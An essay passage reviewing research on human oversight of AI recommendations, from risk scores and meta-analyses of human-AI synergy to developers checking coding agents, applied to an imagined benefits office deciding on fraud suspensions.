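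People also ignore good advice. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's, so a caseworker who has seen one absurd score may disregard the next fifty. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The score recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 percent of defendants, but the share released that way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then drifted back down. (The judges may have had good reasons, so this is evidence that the score had little influence rather than that they were wrong to ignore it.)

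Telling caseworkers to trust a risk score more would lead them to reject fewer correct scores but also to follow more wrong ones. They need to recognize which scores are wrong, and they sometimes manage this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where staff had seen some wrong scores because of a technical glitch. They were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Most of the errors were mild, and staff also had the caller's account to consider.

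Errors become harder to notice as they become rarer. If the model is wrong on one claim in 200 and a careful check takes ten minutes, a caseworker has to check for about 33 hours to find one mistake. Every check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less necessary. One regular AI user in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of how people oversee AI agents (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

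### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and an AI system performed alone and together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons. In over 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

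The experiments scored people on different things, such as accuracy or the quality of a text, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results into a common unit called Hedges' *g*:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two arrangements, and S is the standard deviation of scores within them. J is a small correction for the number of participants, about 0.98 for two groups of 20. If caseworkers in one arrangement average 70 correct answers on a test of 100 claims, with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 means those in the other average about five more.

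People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64, which is called augmentation. But the combination did worse by 0.23 than the better of the person or the AI alone, so on average there was no synergy. Results varied widely around that average.

| Experiments | Synergy (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
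| The AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Task was to choose between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Task was to create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 comparisons involved them, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Showing people an explanation, or how confident the AI was, made no detectable difference on average, though many designers of oversight had hoped it would.

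Two tasks from one earlier study show how relative skill matters. Both used the same interface and pool of participants, and an AI system that was right 73 percent of the time. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have been right more often if they had always followed its answer. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it.

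Some rough arithmetic supports this. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's, and assume that their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on a share *ah* of cases. If the person picks the right answer in a fraction *q* of the cases where exactly one of them has it, and neither finds it otherwise, their joint accuracy is

ah + q[a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

For the fake reviews, the person and the AI would both be right on 40 percent of cases and exactly one would be right on 48 percent, so perfect choices would have brought the pair to 88 percent. Their actual accuracy of 69 percent implies that when only one was right, people chose the correct answer about 60 percent of the time. They needed to do so 69 percent of the time to match the AI alone. For the birds, people needed to choose correctly in 61 percent of such cases to match their own unaided score, and they did so in about 86 percent.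 Synergy was possible in both tasks, but people achieved it only with the birds, where they knew more than the AI.

The formula also implies that the more accurate the AI is, the more often the person with the final decision has to choose correctly in these split cases just to match it. A caseworker who is right on 70 percent of claims has to choose correctly in 79 percent of them to match a model that is right on 90 percent. If the model improves to 99 percent and her accuracy stays the same, she has to choose correctly in 98 percent of the split cases.

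The AI systems in these experiments are older than current models, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. More capable models will more often outperform the people who check them, which makes the loss of 0.54 more relevant than the gain of 0.46. But the experiments measured average performance, mostly on research tasks, so they provide little evidence against keeping an overseer for the rare claims where the model fails badly.

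### Too little chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and argue, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, that the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn when to trust the AI. A typical participant came once, had no practice, judged about 30 cases, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave *outcome feedback*, telling participants the correct answer after each case.

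Synergy averaged −0.17 in comparisons without feedback and +0.12 in those with it, although the true value of either could be zero. The difference was larger when people also saw the AI's explanations, with synergy of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, though only 24 comparisons had both explanations and feedback, and the uncertainty was wide. Explanations may mislead people who can't check them and help those who can find out when the AI's reasons are good.

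The paper's title called learning "crucial" in the December 2025 version and "promising" in the August 2026 version. The weaker word is sensible because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

### Experiments with risk scores

Green and Chen had already tested feedback directly in 2019, with a discouraging result. In an earlier experiment, in June 2018, they asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. About half the participants also saw a risk score. Each prediction earned 1 − (prediction − outcome)², so a prediction of 30 percent for someone who neither missed court nor was arrested again earned 0.91.

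Participants averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, but the score alone would have averaged 0.807. Those who said they had simply followed the score did best. More confident participants did worse, and participants couldn't tell how accurate the score had been on the cases they saw.

Participants also used the score unequally. The score did not include race, but when it was higher than their unaided estimates, it influenced their predictions about Black defendants 26 percent more strongly than their predictions about White defendants. A human check can therefore add bias to a system as well as remove it. The participants were not judges, who might have done better or worse.

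In the second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tried different ways of presenting a score, for loan applicants as well as defendants. The table shows how much of the gap between unaided people and the score alone each version closed. Zero means people did no better than they did unaided, and 1 means they did as well as the score alone.

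| What people saw | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The case and the score together | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| The case first, then the score after making a prediction | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| The case and the score, then the true outcome | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Feedback on outcomes eliminated nearly all of the score's benefit in predictions about defendants and about half of it in predictions about loans, probably because each outcome is either yes or no. After seeing the first outcome, many people began to predict 0 or 100 percent, as though a 30 percent risk estimate had been wrong because the defendant stayed out of trouble.

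This is compatible with Berger and colleagues' warning that people learn poorly from noisy feedback. It suggests that the office should choose its feedback carefully. Telling a caseworker that 12 of her last 50 suspensions were wrongful may teach her more than 50 separate verdicts would, though that would need testing.

Asking people to make a prediction before seeing the score worked best. Seeing the score improved their predictions, but their first predictions were also better than those of people who never saw scores, so they seem to have learned from earlier cases. But people can learn a model's biases the same way, as the experiments with faces and moving dots showed.

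### Clinicians with language models

Medicine has little direct evidence on this question, even though mistakes are serious and clinical trials are routine. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. But *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which looked for studies comparing clinicians who worked with a language model to those who worked without one, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria.

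Clinicians with a model did 4.9 percentage points better on combined scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions. But this estimate came from two studies, and results in a new setting could plausibly range from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Two other studies suggested that the models made diagnoses more accurate, but this finding was also too uncertain to be sure of. The models saved no time overall. They improved the quality of written records, but factual error rates of about 26 to 36 percent, by the studies' own measures, undermined that gain.

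A clinician and a model together did not always do better than the model alone in the studies that tested both. This is consistent with the results from Vaccaro and colleagues, but ten small studies can't show how often it happens or in which kinds of medicine.

### Checking an agent's work

A caseworker who sees a score still has to judge the claim herself, whereas a person who receives finished work from an AI agent has to check it for faults. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 36 people who knew the programming language Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

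They fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases. They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 cases, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35 cases they produced evidence that revealed the fault, but in five of those they did not understand what it meant.

One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. To find the fault, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance wasn't zero. People who caught silent faults spent almost twice as long on the task as people who missed them, and experienced programmers caught more. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

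The participants' checking still helped, since without it all 71 faulty programs would have gone through. But nobody could have told from their confidence which programs were safe. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks they saw their results, and they then caught 51 percent of silent faults, up from 28 percent. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

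The improvement fits the idea that people need feedback, although practice may also explain it. A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it may not be reliable.

Working programmers have larger projects and can choose what to delegate. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent as it ran. They did much of their oversight beforehand, by restricting what it could do, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting the work into small pieces. Then they reviewed what it produced.

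Few developers could review everything. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," one said of serious projects, but others assumed that an agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed for anything odd. In areas they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

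Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary because there is more output than anyone can inspect. That seems fair, but treating passed tests as proof that the code works lets silent faults through. The interviews also suggest that a developer may have more control over the result when she writes the plan and the tests than when she approves the code.

### When the AI is usually better

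If the model is right more often than the caseworker, the office could let it decide. The office has at least three alternatives that require less of her than judging every recommendation.

The office could divide the work. Suppose the model is right on 95 percent of 800 ordinary claims but only 60 percent of 200 claims from seasonal workers, while caseworkers are right on 80 percent of the ordinary claims and 85 percent of the seasonal ones. The model alone would get 880 claims right, and the caseworkers alone 810. If the model decides the ordinary claims and caseworkers decide the seasonal ones, the office gets 930 right, and nobody has to guess on each claim whether to trust the model or the caseworker. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues found had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average synergy in those three was +0.22, but with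 so few experiments that could easily be chance. The office would also have to know where the model is weak, and check again after every retraining.

Thoroughly reviewing a random sample is a better way to estimate how often decisions are wrong than glancing at every file. If a caseworker investigates 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, the office can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. This review won't correct mistakes in files outside the sample, so claimants would still need a quick way to appeal. The office could also add invented files with known faults to the caseworker's queue, to measure how many she catches and keep her alert. If the effect of seeing a failure fades after one good result, the office would have to add these files often.

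The third option is to keep a human veto for reasons other than accuracy. A score estimates the chance of fraud, but the decision to suspend payments also depends on how suspension would affect the family. A caseworker who thinks the model is probably right about a claim may still refuse to stop rent payments for a woman who is due to give birth next week. The caseworker's veto may be the right decision even if it lowers the office's accuracy.

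The score can distort this kind of judgement as well. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) point out that better predictions may not improve decisions if they make people focus more on risk and less on other goals. In their experiment, people who saw risk scores while deciding on government loans became more cautious and gave out 8.3 percent less aid. So a caseworker with a veto needs to know that she has it to protect the family's interests, not to reassess whether there was fraud.

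A one-way veto, which lets the person with the final decision stop a suspension but not order one, would limit the harm she could do to claimants. It could still be unfair if she used it mainly for people who reminded her of herself. The office would have to record each veto and its reason, and compare how often vetoes help different groups.

These options also answer different objections to automation. Dividing the work and sampling are ways to reduce mistakes, so evidence that the model had become better at everything would weaken the case for them. It wouldn't affect the case for a veto based on mercy or on a claimant's right to have a person hear her out.

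### Trials that could settle it

Wang and colleagues call for trials in real clinical workplaces, with methods registered in advance and a focus on errors. Benefits offices could run a similar trial by randomly assigning claims to four groups. In the first, caseworkers never see the model's recommendation. In the second, they see it and make the final decision. In the third, claims are divided by type. In the fourth, the model decides but caseworkers can veto a suspension. To find out how the model would do alone, the offices could record its recommendations on the first group's claims without acting on them.

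Investigators would then establish the truth for a random sample of claims from every group, including claims nobody had found suspicious. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 88 to 90 percent would take about 3,900 investigated claims per group, and more if each caseworker's decisions tend to resemble one another. The imaginary office investigates 750 claims a year, so it would need to run the study with many other offices.

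Measuring accuracy alone would not be enough. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations should consider whether people keep their autonomy and skills, and whether anyone can trace how a decision was made. The offices should at least count wrongful suspensions and missed frauds separately, and record how long each mistake lasted and whom it harmed.

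The trial should also run long enough for caseworkers to learn and for any loss of skill to show. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that a fair comparison lets each arrangement build its own history of learning. It cites a field experiment in which students who had practised with an AI assistant did worse when they worked without it. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance from teachers, largely removed this effect. A short trial that measured only assisted work would have missed it. The offices could therefore take the model away from every group for the last month and compare how well the caseworkers judge claims by themselves.

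If caseworkers with the final decision made fewer serious mistakes than either caseworkers without recommendations or the model alone, their accuracy would justify their authority. If the model alone did better, the offices would have to justify human decisions by some other benefit to claimants, and ask claimants whether they want that benefit even if it means more serious mistakes.
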